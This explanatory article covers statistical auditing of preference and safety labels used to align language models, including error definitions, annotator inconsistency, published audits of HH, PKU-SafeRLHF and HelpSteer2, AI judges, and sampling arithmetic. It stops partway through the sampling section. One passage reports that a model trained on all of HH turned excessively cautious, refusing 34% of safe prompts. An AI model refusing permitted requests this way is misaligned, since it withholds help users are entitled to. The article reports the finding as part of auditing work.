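# Statistical auditing of preference and safety labels used to align AI models

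## What is being audited, and what counts as a wrong label?

Statistical auditing of alignment labels means re-examining a random sample of them to bound the share of all the labels that are wrong. The labels are judgments used to shape an AI model's behaviour, such as that one chatbot answer is better than another or that a piece of text breaks a safety policy. Companies that build large language models use them to train the models, build filters around the models and test the results, so mistakes in the labels can affect all three. Auditors check a sample because expert review of every label would cost too much. Their methods come from factories and armies that had to decide whether to accept a delivery after inspecting part of it. Labels are harder to audit than bolts because competent people can disagree about whether a label is wrong, whereas they can usually agree on whether a bolt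 is defective.

### Preference labels and safety labels

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt an annotator judged better, or less harmful. A safety label records whether a prompt or an answer breaks a stated safety policy, often with a category such as violence or self-harm. Annotators may be crowdworkers, contractors with some training, specialists such as doctors, or language models given the same instructions.

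Collection methods differ even between datasets with the same purpose. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two public datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compare two answers side by side and either declare a tie or choose the better one and say whether it is better by a little or a lot. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators score each answer separately from 1 to 5, and the preference comes from the difference between the scores.

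Developers commonly use preference labels to fit a reward model, a second model that learns to score answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The usual fitting rule is the Bradley-Terry formula, under which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

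and r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. For each pair, training reduces the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which pushes the scores apart in the direction that the label indicates. A wrong label swaps the two scores in this expression and pushes the other way. It also pushes harder. Suppose the reward model already ranks a pair correctly by a margin of 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%. The slope of the loss at that point is 0.12 for a correct label and 0.88 for a swapped one, so a single wrong label cancels about seven right ones on similar pairs.

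Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies the same loss to the language model, without a separate reward model, and replaces each score with β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer y after prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model assigned to it, and β is a constant. A swapped label directly makes the worse answer more likely relative to the better one.

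Both methods use only differences between scores. Adding 10 to the scores of both answers doesn't change the formula's result, so preference labels carry no information about how high a score an answer needs to be acceptable. Safety labels supply that information. Developers use them to train classifiers such as Llama Guard, which filters unsafe prompts and answers. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) points out that all these uses assume that human judgments yield a valid signal when properly combined. It also points out that most of the major RLHF papers leave out the agreement statistics that would help a reader test this assumption.

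### The error rate and its upper bound

An audit starts with a specified set of submitted labels, such as the 40,000 preference labels that one contractor delivered in March. A checker, either a person or an AI model, re-examines some of them. The reference label is the one the auditor treats as correct, and it comes from an expert or from a panel that settles disagreements. A label error is a submitted label that differs from the reference label under a written rule. If K of the N labels in the set are label errors, the set's error rate is K/N. A batch is a set that the auditor accepts or rejects as a whole.

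Nobody can know K without checking every label, so the common practice is to inspect n labels, find k errors and report k/n. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) object in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* that this figure alone does not show how precise it is. Suppose a checker draws 200 labels at random from a large set and finds four errors. The best estimate of the error rate is 2%. But if the true rate were 4.5%, about one such sample in twenty would still contain four errors or fewer, so 4.5% is the upper bound at 95% confidence. A developer who needs the rate to stay under 3% therefore cannot accept the set on this evidence, even though the estimate is 2%.

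Instead of checking labels, many projects give the same items to several annotators and measure how often they agree. The 2024 paper also questions this method, because well-known datasets with high agreement have turned out to contain many errors. Annotators who misread the guidelines in the same way will agree on the wrong label.

### How earlier dataset builders measured errors

Few builders of research datasets have put a bound on their data's error rate. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets, from leading conferences and journals in language technology. It graded quality management in the 314 papers whose data people had labelled, written or validated. It rated 30% of these "subpar", the lowest class, about 45% sufficient and 25% excellent. The subpar papers reported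 no agreement figure, validation, manual inspection or error rate, and relied at most on combining several annotators' answers.

Only 18% of the papers with human annotation reported an error rate. The average rate was 8.27% and the median was 6%. Most of these rates came from a subset of the data, and the median subset held 200 items. No paper gave a statistical reason for its sample size. Authors chose round numbers such as 100 or 200, or a fixed share such as 5%. The surveyors calculated 95% confidence intervals for the published rates, and almost all of the intervals were very wide. They recommend inspecting at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller.

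These figures come from a collection that dates from November 2022, before most public preference datasets appeared, and covers no company's internal labels. The first author alone assigned all the grades, using what the papers disclosed, so the grades may miss good practice that went unreported. But the sample leans towards popular datasets from selective venues, and the authors consider their picture optimistic.

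The team that built TACRED, a dataset about relations between people, companies and other named things, inspected 300 items and estimated an error rate of about 6.7%. A later team inspected every item and found 23.9% wrong. Klie and colleagues cite the case in their survey as a warning against small samples, but if the 300 items were drawn at random, chance cannot explain the gap. Finding 20 errors in 300 items gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 10%, far below 23.9%. More likely, the two teams counted different things as errors, or the first team overlooked many. Checking ten times as many items by the first team's standard would probably have produced a similarly low figure with a narrower interval.

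### Slips, misreadings, gaps and disagreements

What an audit should count depends on why a submitted label differs from the reference label.

The simplest reason for a wrong label is a slip, where an annotator who knows the rule presses the wrong key or stops paying attention after hours of work. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classes slips, fatigue and memory lapses as random error, the part of labeling error that better working conditions or better-tuned models can reduce.

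Misread guidelines do more damage, because the annotator repeats the mistake. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found an example in DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people each rated for safety. The task was to judge the chatbot's reply. The researchers fitted a small set of readable rules to each annotator's ratings and compared them with the rules that best fitted the safety experts' labels. Some annotators had systematically marked conversations as unsafe because the user's message was harmful, even when the chatbot had responded safely. Those labels are errors under the written task, and clearer instructions would prevent most of them.

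Labels can also be disputed because of a gap in the guidelines. Other DICES annotators marked a reply as unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or because it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts labelled these replies safe, but the policy did not clearly cover either situation. Counting such labels as annotator errors would inflate the error rate and hide the gap, which a new sentence in the policy could fix. Some datasets, such as the widely used safety dataset BeaverTails, come without detailed guidelines. When Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label the part of BeaverTails on drugs and weapons, pairs of models gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of the items. Without a written rule, nobody can tell which model was wrong.

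Disagreement is legitimate when careful people still differ under guidelines that are as clear as anyone can make them. Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and sorted them by cause. More than 75% involved factors such as length, complexity or a prompt open to two sensible readings. Faults in the answers that some annotators had missed or forgiven contributed to 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Oesterling and colleagues concede that legitimate disagreement is hard to separate from gaps in the guidelines, because closing a gap requires choosing between values.

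*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a practical way to tell error from legitimate variation. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences, saying whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four saw all the labels and reasons without names, including their own, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given a reason for it rejected their own reason. The annotators rejected 11% of their own 1,933 reasons. When a majority of the other three decided instead, the share rose to 17%. The items came from a pool with known disagreement, so neither figure is a good guide to error rates in ordinary data. The difference between the figures matters more, because the same people rejected about 50%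 more reasons when they judged each other's work instead of their own.

What counts as a wrong label depends partly on the labels' purpose. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, which surveys what people believe, from prescriptive annotation, which asks annotators to apply one belief set by the guidelines. Safety labels under a company's policy are prescriptive, so an annotator who dislikes the policy can label sincerely and still be wrong. Preference labels can be either. If the question is "which answer do you like better?", a wrong label is almost always a slip. If it is "which answer follows these guidelines better?", an expert can overrule the annotator. An auditor who applies the second standard to labels given under the first will report a high but largely meaningless error rate.

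### "Less harmful" and "safe"

A preference label about harm records which of two answers is less harmful, so the preferred answer can still fail a safety label, which judges each answer against a policy. In an invented example, a user writes that his former partner has moved and blocked his number, and asks how to find her new address. Answer A explains how to hide a tracking device in her car. Answer B suggests phoning her employer and posing as a courier. The safety policy forbids help in locating a person who has cut off contact, so both answers are unsafe, whichever one is labeled less harmful.

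An annotator marks answer B as less harmful than answer A, and the expert agrees because the covert tracking in A is a more serious intrusion. The preference label is correct. Someone then reuses the data and stores every preferred answer as an example of safe text. The label "safe" on B is wrong, since both answers break the policy. The annotator's judgment hasn't changed, but the reference label has, because the question is now whether B is safe rather than whether it is less harmful than A.

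A preference label can also be wrong when the safety labels are correct. For example, two answers about cooking pasta may both be correctly labeled safe, but the annotator may have preferred the one that overcooks it by boiling it for forty minutes. The error rate for one kind of label therefore can't be used to infer the error rate for the other, and an audit that checked only the comparisons could pass a dataset in which many of the preferred answers are unsafe. This matters less for a reward model, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the comparison, but it would be a serious problem for a safety classifier trained on the same data.

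### Responses with no preference behind them

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute the assumption used so far, that an annotator who picks an answer prefers it. They draw on sixty years of research in which people readily answered survey questions they had no opinion on, and they sort annotators' responses into four kinds. A non-attitude has no preference behind it. A constructed preference is a judgment the annotator forms on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind, and a different wording might reverse it. A measurement artifact comes from confusion about the task. A genuine preference tends to hold across occasions and wordings.

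Their diagnostics test whether annotators are consistent. The auditor shows an annotator the same item again later, a reworded version, or the two answers in the opposite order, and checks whether the response holds. Another test compares a person's positions on different items that involve the same value. The researchers had no new large experiment on which to run these tests, so they searched existing data for items that happened to repeat. PRISM, a dataset of scored chatbot answers, contained 683 pairs of near-identical items that one person had rated twice, and in 20% of them the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. For rewordings, they used *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 annotators rated how harmful 150 prompts were. In 29% of 281 comparisons of prompts with the same meaning, the ratings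 differed by more than 15 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to the same request in other words.

The researchers then took the 44 PRISM cases in which the item was identical but the scores still diverged, and judged 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. Because all 44 were known inconsistencies, this does not mean that 57% of all PRISM ratings are non-attitudes.

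Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority classification, harmful or not, for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. If that is right, inconsistent annotators pull the majority towards leniency as well as adding noise, so their effect does not simply average out.

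The headline figure of 18.6% appears to combine two comparisons. In the simulation described in the paper's appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five annotators for each prompt and compared the majority verdicts with those of panels from the whole pool. Panels from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, but 11.3% looks like the better estimate of what removing inconsistent annotators does. The measure of inconsistency is also open to question. For this analysis it was the spread of a person's ratings over different prompts on one theme, relative to the spread of that person's ratings in general. Someone who carefully separates mild requests from grave ones within a theme would also score as inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether this kind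 of filtering makes a better reward model.

Other researchers would keep much of the data that a disagreement filter removes. *PluriHarms* collected ratings specifically to study borderline cases, and found that education and experience of toxic content, in combination with the content of the prompt, explained systematic differences between annotators. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators, and separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn to represent.

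The strongest evidence on this side comes from a study in which Jafari and colleagues asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to mental-health prompts using a shared, calibrated rubric. Inter-rater reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, while researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a developer would most want a firm answer. In interviews, each described a coherent approach. One put safety first, one put keeping the patient engaged first, and one gave most weight to culture. With so few raters, the study shows only that such disagreement can exist. That is still a problem for auditors, because an audit's reported error rate would have depended on which psychiatrist supplied the reference labels.

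The two sides are largely describing different problems, since Ghafouri and colleagues are mainly concerned with people who contradict themselves, and the psychiatrists contradicted each other. Repeated items help to tell the two apart. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is practical for routine work. An audit can then discount responses that annotators contradict when they see the same item again. It can report stable disagreement among qualified people separately from errors until someone with the authority to do so settles the policy. Repeated items can't detect a misunderstanding that an annotator applies consistently, such as always taking "helpful" to mean "comforting". Only interviews or comparisons between groups of annotators will reveal it.

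### What to write down before sampling

An auditor who defines error after seeing the results can change the error rate substantially without changing any labels, so the rules should be fixed in advance. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), a small study of AI judges, planned its human labelling this way. Before the judges were first run, it fixed the 120 outputs to be labelled, the labelling sheet and the instructions, and barred the author from annotating. It also set a minimum level of agreement, below which the paper may not describe the judges' scores as checked against a human. The human labels were not yet available when the paper came out.

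An audit starts with a decision rule, which must specify the version of the policy or guidelines, whether the label applies to the prompt, the answer or the whole conversation, and how checkers should handle cases the guidelines don't cover. For preference labels, it should also specify whether a submitted preference counts as an error when the reference label is a tie. Checkers should work in the same format as the annotators did. Ghafouri and colleagues recall an old finding from psychology that people may choose one option in a direct comparison but give the other a higher score, so an auditor who uses separate scores to check side-by-side choices may record errors where there were none.

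The second item is how to settle disagreements between annotators. In the survey of 591 papers, 46% of those with labelling tasks did not clearly report how they combined several annotators' answers into one label. Majority voting was the most common method among the rest. The choice of method can change the result considerably. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of harms to disabled people in the output of language models, two annotators judged each response. Where they agreed, they judged 17.5% of the responses harmful. A fifth rater then decided the 143 disputed cases and found 57 of them (40%) harmful, which raised the overall rate to 23.6%. Dropping the disputed cases would have saved money and effort, but it would also have removed the group in which harm was most frequent.

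An audit can also sort errors into severity classes, because an error rate that counts all mistakes equally can hide a few serious ones. On ordered scales, Xu and colleagues separate errors of one step, which usually reflect an unclear boundary, from errors of two or more steps, which suggest that the annotator misunderstood the concept. The same division suits graded preference labels, where rating the wrong answer "much better" is a more serious error than rating the right one "slightly better" instead of "much better". For safety labels, the direction of the error also matters. An auditor might put labeling weapon instructions "safe" in the most serious class and labeling a recipe "unsafe" in the least serious, and set a separate limit for each.

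The last decision is whether checkers see the submitted label. Seeing it makes the work faster but can pull their judgment towards it, which is called anchoring. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual dataset about speakers' attributes, therefore showed annotators a language model's labels only after they had recorded their own. But two careful people may choose different labels that are both defensible, and a blind comparison counts every such case as an error. Weber-Genzel and colleagues avoided this by asking instead whether the existing label made sense. An audit can combine the two methods by having the checker first label the item blind, then see the submitted label and judge whether it is defensible under the rule. The first step gives a rate of disagreement and the second a rate of error, and the written plan should specify which rate the upper bound will cover.

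## What have audits of widely used alignment datasets found?

Four published audits of alignment data examined HH, the Helpful and Harmless dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. Their figures differ widely, mostly because the auditors counted different things. HH contains 160,800 pairs of answers for training and 8,552 for testing. In the helpful part, almost three quarters of the data, crowdworkers asked a chatbot for advice and picked the more helpful of two answers. In the harmless part, they tried to provoke the chatbot into harmful answers and marked the more harmful of two answers. Anthropic deliberately gave them no definition of harm. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers had used HH to train more than 200 models.

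### Preferred answers that are harmful or useless

Chehbouni and colleagues checked whether the preferred answers in the harmless part were harmless. They read 400 conversations to develop a set of categories, then labelled a random 10% of the roughly 42,000 conversations themselves, labelling each of these 4,200 once. They classed an answer as acceptable if the chatbot declined for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. They classed it as unhelpful if the chatbot failed to respond properly, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense, and as harmful if it gave the user what they wanted or expressed a harmful opinion about a minority. Of the preferred answers, 11.8% were acceptable, 44.5% were unhelpful and 43.7% were harmful.

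The sample was random and large, so sampling error is small, with a 95% confidence interval around 43.7% of about 42% to 45%. The checkers' judgment is a bigger source of doubt. In an additional check of 400 conversations, two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Given the sizes of the categories, that means they gave the same label to about 70% of the conversations. For example, one annotator considered a cautious reply about the Black Lives Matter movement harmful, and the other found it acceptable. Their disagreements largely cancelled out in the totals, with one annotator counting 162 harmful answers and the other 170.

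The result applies to the preferred answers in the harmless part of HH, and shows what a developer would get by treating them as examples of safe behaviour. It is not an error rate for the preference labels, because the audit didn't test whether the crowdworkers had picked the less harmful answer. The unhelpful answers may also affect models trained on them. When the researchers trained GPT-2 Large, an older language model, on only the helpful part, "sorry" appeared in 0.1% of its outputs. After training on all of HH, the word appeared in 20%, and the model refused 34% of the safe prompts in a test of excessive caution, up from 0.1%. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to imitate a chatbot that doesn't understand the question.

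In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) looked for pairs in which the preferred answer was safe and the rejected one unsafe. They searched PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University with 43,452 pairs, and 49,388 single-turn pairs from HH. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify every answer as safe or unsafe under a policy on dangerous content, hate speech, sexual material and harassment. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the model judged 82.2% of the preferred answers unsafe and 2.1% of the rejected answers safe. The corresponding figures for the HH pairs were 6.6% and 87.2%. Only 16.0% of the PKU pairs and 8.0% of the HH pairs met both criteria.

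The paper describes the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF as "effectively inverted", and its own numbers contradict this. Both percentages are shares of all the pairs, and a pair can fail on both counts. A truly inverted pair is one that does, because its preferred answer is unsafe and its rejected answer is safe. The size of this group follows by subtraction:

inverted = (preferred unsafe) + (rejected safe) − (removed by the filter)

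PKU-SafeRLHF: 82.2% + 2.1% − 84.0% = 0.3%

HH: 6.6% + 87.2% − 92.0% = 1.8%

In about 82% of the PKU pairs both answers were unsafe, and in about 85% of the HH pairs both were safe. Dropping such pairs suited the filter's purpose, but their preference labels may still be correct. The high share of safe pairs in HH is unsurprising because the harmless part has only about 42,000 training pairs, so a set of 49,388 must include many ordinary requests for help.

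Kumar and colleagues tested their judge against two human annotators on 200 answers and found 93% agreement. Of the 14 disagreements, 13 were harmful answers that the judge had passed as safe. These answers came from models under test, not from the two datasets, so the judge's miss rate may be different on the datasets. If the rate is similar on HH, the 6.6% figure is too low, because the judge passed nearly all of the preferred answers and would have missed harm in some of them.

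### Safety labels that disagree with their neighbours

In an earlier audit, *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) took their main figures from an algorithm, without using a checker. They ran it over 11 sets of safety labels and reported finding and fixing errors in 6.16% of the labels on average. The algorithm relies on the assumption that texts with similar content have the same true label. It uses the agreement between the labels of similar texts to estimate how often annotators confuse one class with another, then picks out the labels that are probably wrong.

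The 6.16% average is the unweighted mean of 11 rates, seven of which come from a single source, Civil Comments, a collection of public online comments that annotators marked for toxicity, insults, threats and other categories. Those seven rates average 4.1%, while the rates for the four sets of chatbot conversations average 9.7%. The four rates are 4.46% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 6.96% for the related dataset BeaverTails, 12.36% for a set of Anthropic's conversations with people who attacked its models, and 15.11% for the harmless part of HH.

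Zhu and colleagues note that human annotators had not fully verified these rates. Some of the flagged labels will be correct. When *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* applied a comparable method to standard machine-learning test sets, crowdworkers confirmed an average of 51% of the flagged labels as wrong. At that rate, the figure for HH would fall from 15% to below 8%. Errors that the algorithm missed would raise the figure again. The algorithm is likely to miss errors that annotators made consistently, because a wrong label looks normal when similar wrong labels surround it.

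HH came out worst, and at least part of its 15% seems to come from reading relative labels as absolute ones. In one of the paper's examples, the chatbot explains how to drug someone at a bar, and the algorithm changed the label from "harmless" to "harmful". The answer had presumably been labeled "harmless" because it was preferred to something worse.

### Preference labels that point the wrong way

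The most extensive audit so far, by a team at Google, does test preference labels as comparisons. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, wanted to find faulty pairs without paying an AI judge to read all 160,800. Their flagging method first finds, for each pair, the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts. It then measures how much each of these neighbours changes the probability that a language model assigns to the annotator's choice:

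e = (1/15) Σ_j [log P(y | neighbour j, x) − log P(y | x)]

Here x is the conversation with its two answers, y is the answer the annotator preferred, and the sum runs over the 15 neighbours, each given to the model as a worked example with its own label. The researchers standardized e against its values in the neighbourhood and flagged the 8,500 pairs (5.3%) furthest from the median in either direction. A very low value means the label looked plausible until the model was given similar cases with their annotators' labels. A very high value usually means the label looked so implausible at the start that almost any example made it look more plausible. Scoring the whole dataset took less than ten hours on one graphics processor.

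Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as the AI judge, then compared each flagged pair with the neighbour that had most reduced the probability of the pair's label. It was instructed to report a contradiction only if at least one of the two labels was objectively the wrong way round, and to ignore matters of taste. It judged the flagged pair to be mislabelled in 32.4% of 8,485 cases, compared with 14.9% for 1,490 pairs drawn at random.

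The flagging method more than doubled the judge's rate of finding faults. But the checking procedure doesn't support concluding that 14.9% of HH's preference labels are wrong, even though the sample was random. A single AI judge decided every case in the training data, with no new human labels. It saw each random pair only beside its most contradicting neighbour, which could raise the rate by giving the judge a reason to doubt the label. The instruction to ignore close calls could lower it. The judge also ranked harmlessness above helpfulness throughout HH, while the original crowdworkers had followed different instructions in the dataset's two parts. Some of the labels it counted as faults may therefore have been correct under the annotators' instructions.

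A second random sample of 350 pairs in the same paper had a fault rate of 19.7%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so the result may also depend on details of the procedure. A fault rate of 14.9% would mean about 24,000 faulty pairs in the training data, of which the flagged list contained only 2,750.

Song and colleagues also audited HelpSteer2, in which answers are scored separately. Of the 8,433 answers with the top grade for helpfulness, they flagged 344 that made the model worse at predicting other top-graded answers. They looked for a similar answer graded 0 or 1 to pair with each, which produced 70 pairs. Gemini found a real contradiction in 18 of these (25.7%), compared with 4 of 70 pairs (5.7%) from the unflagged answers. In one case, an answer listing five unverifiable sources on road reporting received full marks, while another annotator gave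 a low grade to an answer with invented statistics on the same subject. With so few pairs, the true rate for unflagged pairs could easily be anywhere from 2% to 14%. That rate also applies only to top-graded answers with a similar but badly graded counterpart, which few have.

### Three AI judges on the same pairs

Errors in test data penalize a model for choosing the better answer. In one test conversation, a user who has been drinking asks whether he can drive. The annotator preferred a reply suggesting that he try driving first over one offering to call a taxi. Song and colleagues flagged 450 of the test pairs, and Gemini identified 191 wrong labels among these and their neighbours. It marked the label as wrong in 31.5% of the flagged pairs, compared with 18.4% of a random comparison group.

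The researchers also had Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 judge the flagged test pairs. Gemini found a contradiction in 38.4% of the cases, Llama in 35.0% and Claude in 25.2%. All three gave the same verdict on only 48%. If they had answered independently of one another, with the same shares of yes and no, they would have agreed on about 33%. Gemini alone had identified 191 wrong labels. At least two of the three judges agreed that 118 labels were wrong, including about 20 that Gemini had not identified, and all three agreed on 38.

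Strictness can't explain most of the differences between the judges, although the researchers cite it as the main cause. If the judges differed only in how bad a label had to be before they objected, the other two would have rejected every label that Claude rejected, and all three would have agreed on about 87% of the pairs. They must often have objected to different labels. These pairs were unusually difficult, selected because a model flagged their labels as odd, so the judges would probably agree more often on ordinary pairs. Still, only one of the three judges ruled on the 8,485 flagged cases of the same kind in the training data.

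As further evidence, the paper reports that three language models disagreed with the human label on 73% to 83% of the errors Gemini had confirmed, compared with 35% to 39% of all test pairs. Much of this gap comes from the flagging, since the same models also disagreed with the label on 53% to 61% of the flagged pairs that Gemini had cleared. Gemini's verdict adds information, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

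### What happened when researchers repaired the labels

If the labels that an audit rejects are wrong, training without them should produce a better model. Song and colleagues tested this by using DPO to train a nine-billion-parameter model on four versions of HH. The first was the original, with 160,490 usable pairs. For the second, they deleted 3,830 pairs that Gemini had found faulty but kept a few faulty pairs with rare prompts. For the third, they swapped the labels of 2,890 faulty pairs and deleted the 974 for which swapping made no sense. For the fourth, they deleted 8,344 of the 8,500 flagged pairs without using a judge.

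On the original test data, the model trained on unrepaired labels ranked 68.45% of the pairs in the same order as the annotators. The model trained on swapped labels reached 68.96%, and the other two versions fell in between. A second run with swapped labels, on an earlier version of the training software, reached 68.55%. The gain of 0.51 percentage points over unrepaired labels is therefore only slightly larger than the 0.41-point difference between the two runs with swapped labels.

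The paper puts more weight on 142 test pairs whose labels Gemini had reversed. The best versions improved accuracy on these pairs from 69.0% to 72.5%, or five more pairs. A more careful experiment continued the training from a shared starting point, five times with the swapped labels and five times without. Every run with swapped labels did better on these pairs than every run without, by an average of 3.6 points. Over the whole corrected test set, the average gain was 0.15 points. The improvement on the reversed pairs is therefore probably real, but it partly measures agreement with Gemini, which decided the right answers. This is less of a concern because the version trained without a judge did just as well on these pairs as the best version trained with one.

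The training runs also gave some support to the judge's verdicts. A model trained on the unrepaired data ranked 71% of a sample of clean training pairs as labelled, but only 41% of the pairs that Gemini had judged faulty. Although it had seen the labels on those pairs in training, it mostly learned the opposite ranking from the rest of the data. This shows that the labels conflict with most labels on similar pairs, which could be because they are mistakes or because they reflect a considered minority opinion.

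Small numbers of contradictory labels may matter more for safety than for average accuracy. *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025) describes a test in which researchers scored every answer in PKU-SafeRLHF with the safety classifier MD-Judge, then removed pairs in which the rejected answer was safer than the preferred one by more than 0.25 on a probability scale. These pairs were a small part of the data, but the model trained without them was significantly safer under the same training settings. The researchers also found it hard to predict a trained model's weak spots from the labels. In one harm category they examined for this, the preference labels were not noticeably worse than elsewhere.

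### Corrected versions

The corrected datasets in this literature mostly come from users of the original datasets, who publish them alongside the originals. Kumar and colleagues released their 10,931 surviving pairs as PiKacHHU, and Zhu and colleagues released their cleaning software. *DRAFT* (2026), a paper on detecting unsafe behaviour by AI agents, describes some labels in existing agent-safety data as controversial. Its researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to help correct the labels in one such dataset, ASSEBench, and reported results on the new version separately. A score on one version is a poor guide to the score on the other, so users need to know which labels a published result refers to.

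A clearer example of makers withdrawing a dataset comes from outside alignment data. Chehbouni and colleagues describe LAION-5B, a huge collection of images and captions that went offline after an investigator found child sexual abuse material in it. It was withdrawn for illegal content, which is much easier to establish than a wrong preference.

### Why figures for the same data differ

| Audit and data | Selection | Checker | What counted | Result |
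|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chehbouni and colleagues: HH, harmless part | Random 10% (4,200) | The researchers, one label each | Preferred answer is harmful | 43.7% |
| | | | Preferred answer is unhelpful | 44.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues: HH, harmless part | Whole set | Algorithm | Safety label conflicts with similar texts | 15.1% |
| BeaverTails | Whole set | Algorithm | Same | 7.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Whole set | Algorithm | Same | 4.5% |
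| Song and colleagues: HH, training pairs | Random (1,490) | Gemini, beside the most contradicting neighbour | Preference label is the wrong way round | 14.9% |
| | Flagged (8,485) | Same | Same | 32.4% |
| HH, test pairs | Random | Same | Same | 18.4% |
| | Flagged (448) | Same | Same | 31.5% |
| HelpSteer2, top-graded answers with a badly graded counterpart | Unflagged (70) | Gemini | Grades contradict each other | 5.7% |
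| | Flagged (70) | Same | Same | 25.7% |
| Kumar and colleagues: HH, single-turn pairs | All 49,388 | GPT-4o-mini | Preferred answer is unsafe | 6.6% |
| | | | Preferred unsafe and rejected safe | 1.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | All 43,452 | GPT-4o-mini | Preferred answer is unsafe | 82.2% |
| | | | Preferred unsafe and rejected safe | 0.3% |

The measured error rate depends most on how error is defined. For PKU-SafeRLHF, with the same pairs and the same judge, the rate is 82.2% if an error means that the preferred answer is unsafe, but 0.3% if it means that the labels are inverted. For HH's training pairs, the selection of pairs roughly doubles the rate, with the same judge and definition. When three models checked the same test pairs, the share of contradictions ranged from 25% to 38% depending on the model.

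The effect of the subset is harder to isolate, but a rough calculation suggests it could account for most of the gap between two audits of HH's preferred answers, one of which found 43.7% harmful and the other 6.6%. The first audit covered only the harmless part, which makes up about 26% of the training data. If the preferred answers in the helpful part were all safe, and the second audit's single-turn pairs had the same mix of helpful and harmless data as the whole, the first audit's result would imply a rate of about 12% in the second. A lenient judge and a narrower policy could explain the remaining difference.

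The 43.7% figure is relevant to a developer who wants examples of safe answers. For someone fitting a reward model, the closest figure is the 14.9%, though the doubts about how the judge arrived at it still apply. Neither figure covers the labels that companies collect privately under detailed guidelines.

Only the random samples can support a bound, and only for the question that the checker answered. At 95% confidence, the upper bound is about 45% for harmful preferred answers in the harmless part of HH and about 16% for training pairs that Gemini would fault beside their worst neighbour. The design of *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) is closer to a proper audit, although its datasets test factual consistency and paraphrase and are not directly connected with alignment. The study compared the original labels with language models' predictions and had experts re-annotate examples to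 decide which was right. In MNBM, a dataset of summaries, 16.9% of the sampled labels were wrong, from which the study calculated, given the sample size, that at least 11.6% of all the labels were wrong. Its lower bounds for other datasets ranged from 3% to 15.8%. A lower bound is enough to prove that a dataset has a problem, but accepting a dataset requires an upper bound, and the number of checks needed depends on how low that bound has to be.

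## How many labels must be checked to bound an error rate?

If a checker finds no errors in 299 randomly chosen labels, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate of the whole set is at most 1%. Establishing a bound below 1%, or the same bound when the sample contains errors, requires more checks. The calculations below assume the checker's verdicts are correct, so they cover only the uncertainty from checking a sample rather than every label.

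### Drawing the sample

In a simple random sample without replacement, every possible group of n labels has the same chance of selection, and no label appears twice. To draw one, the auditor numbers all N labels, has a computer shuffle the numbers, and sends the checker the labels that match the first n numbers in the shuffled list. Recording the random seed, the number that started the shuffle, lets someone else reproduce the draw.

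If K of the N labels are wrong, the number of errors X in the sample follows the hypergeometric distribution:

P(X = k) = C(K, k) × C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The numerator counts the samples with exactly k wrong labels, and the denominator counts all possible samples.

When the sample is a small part of the set, removing a label hardly changes the mix of those that remain. The simpler binomial distribution is then close enough, with p = K/N:

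P(X = k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

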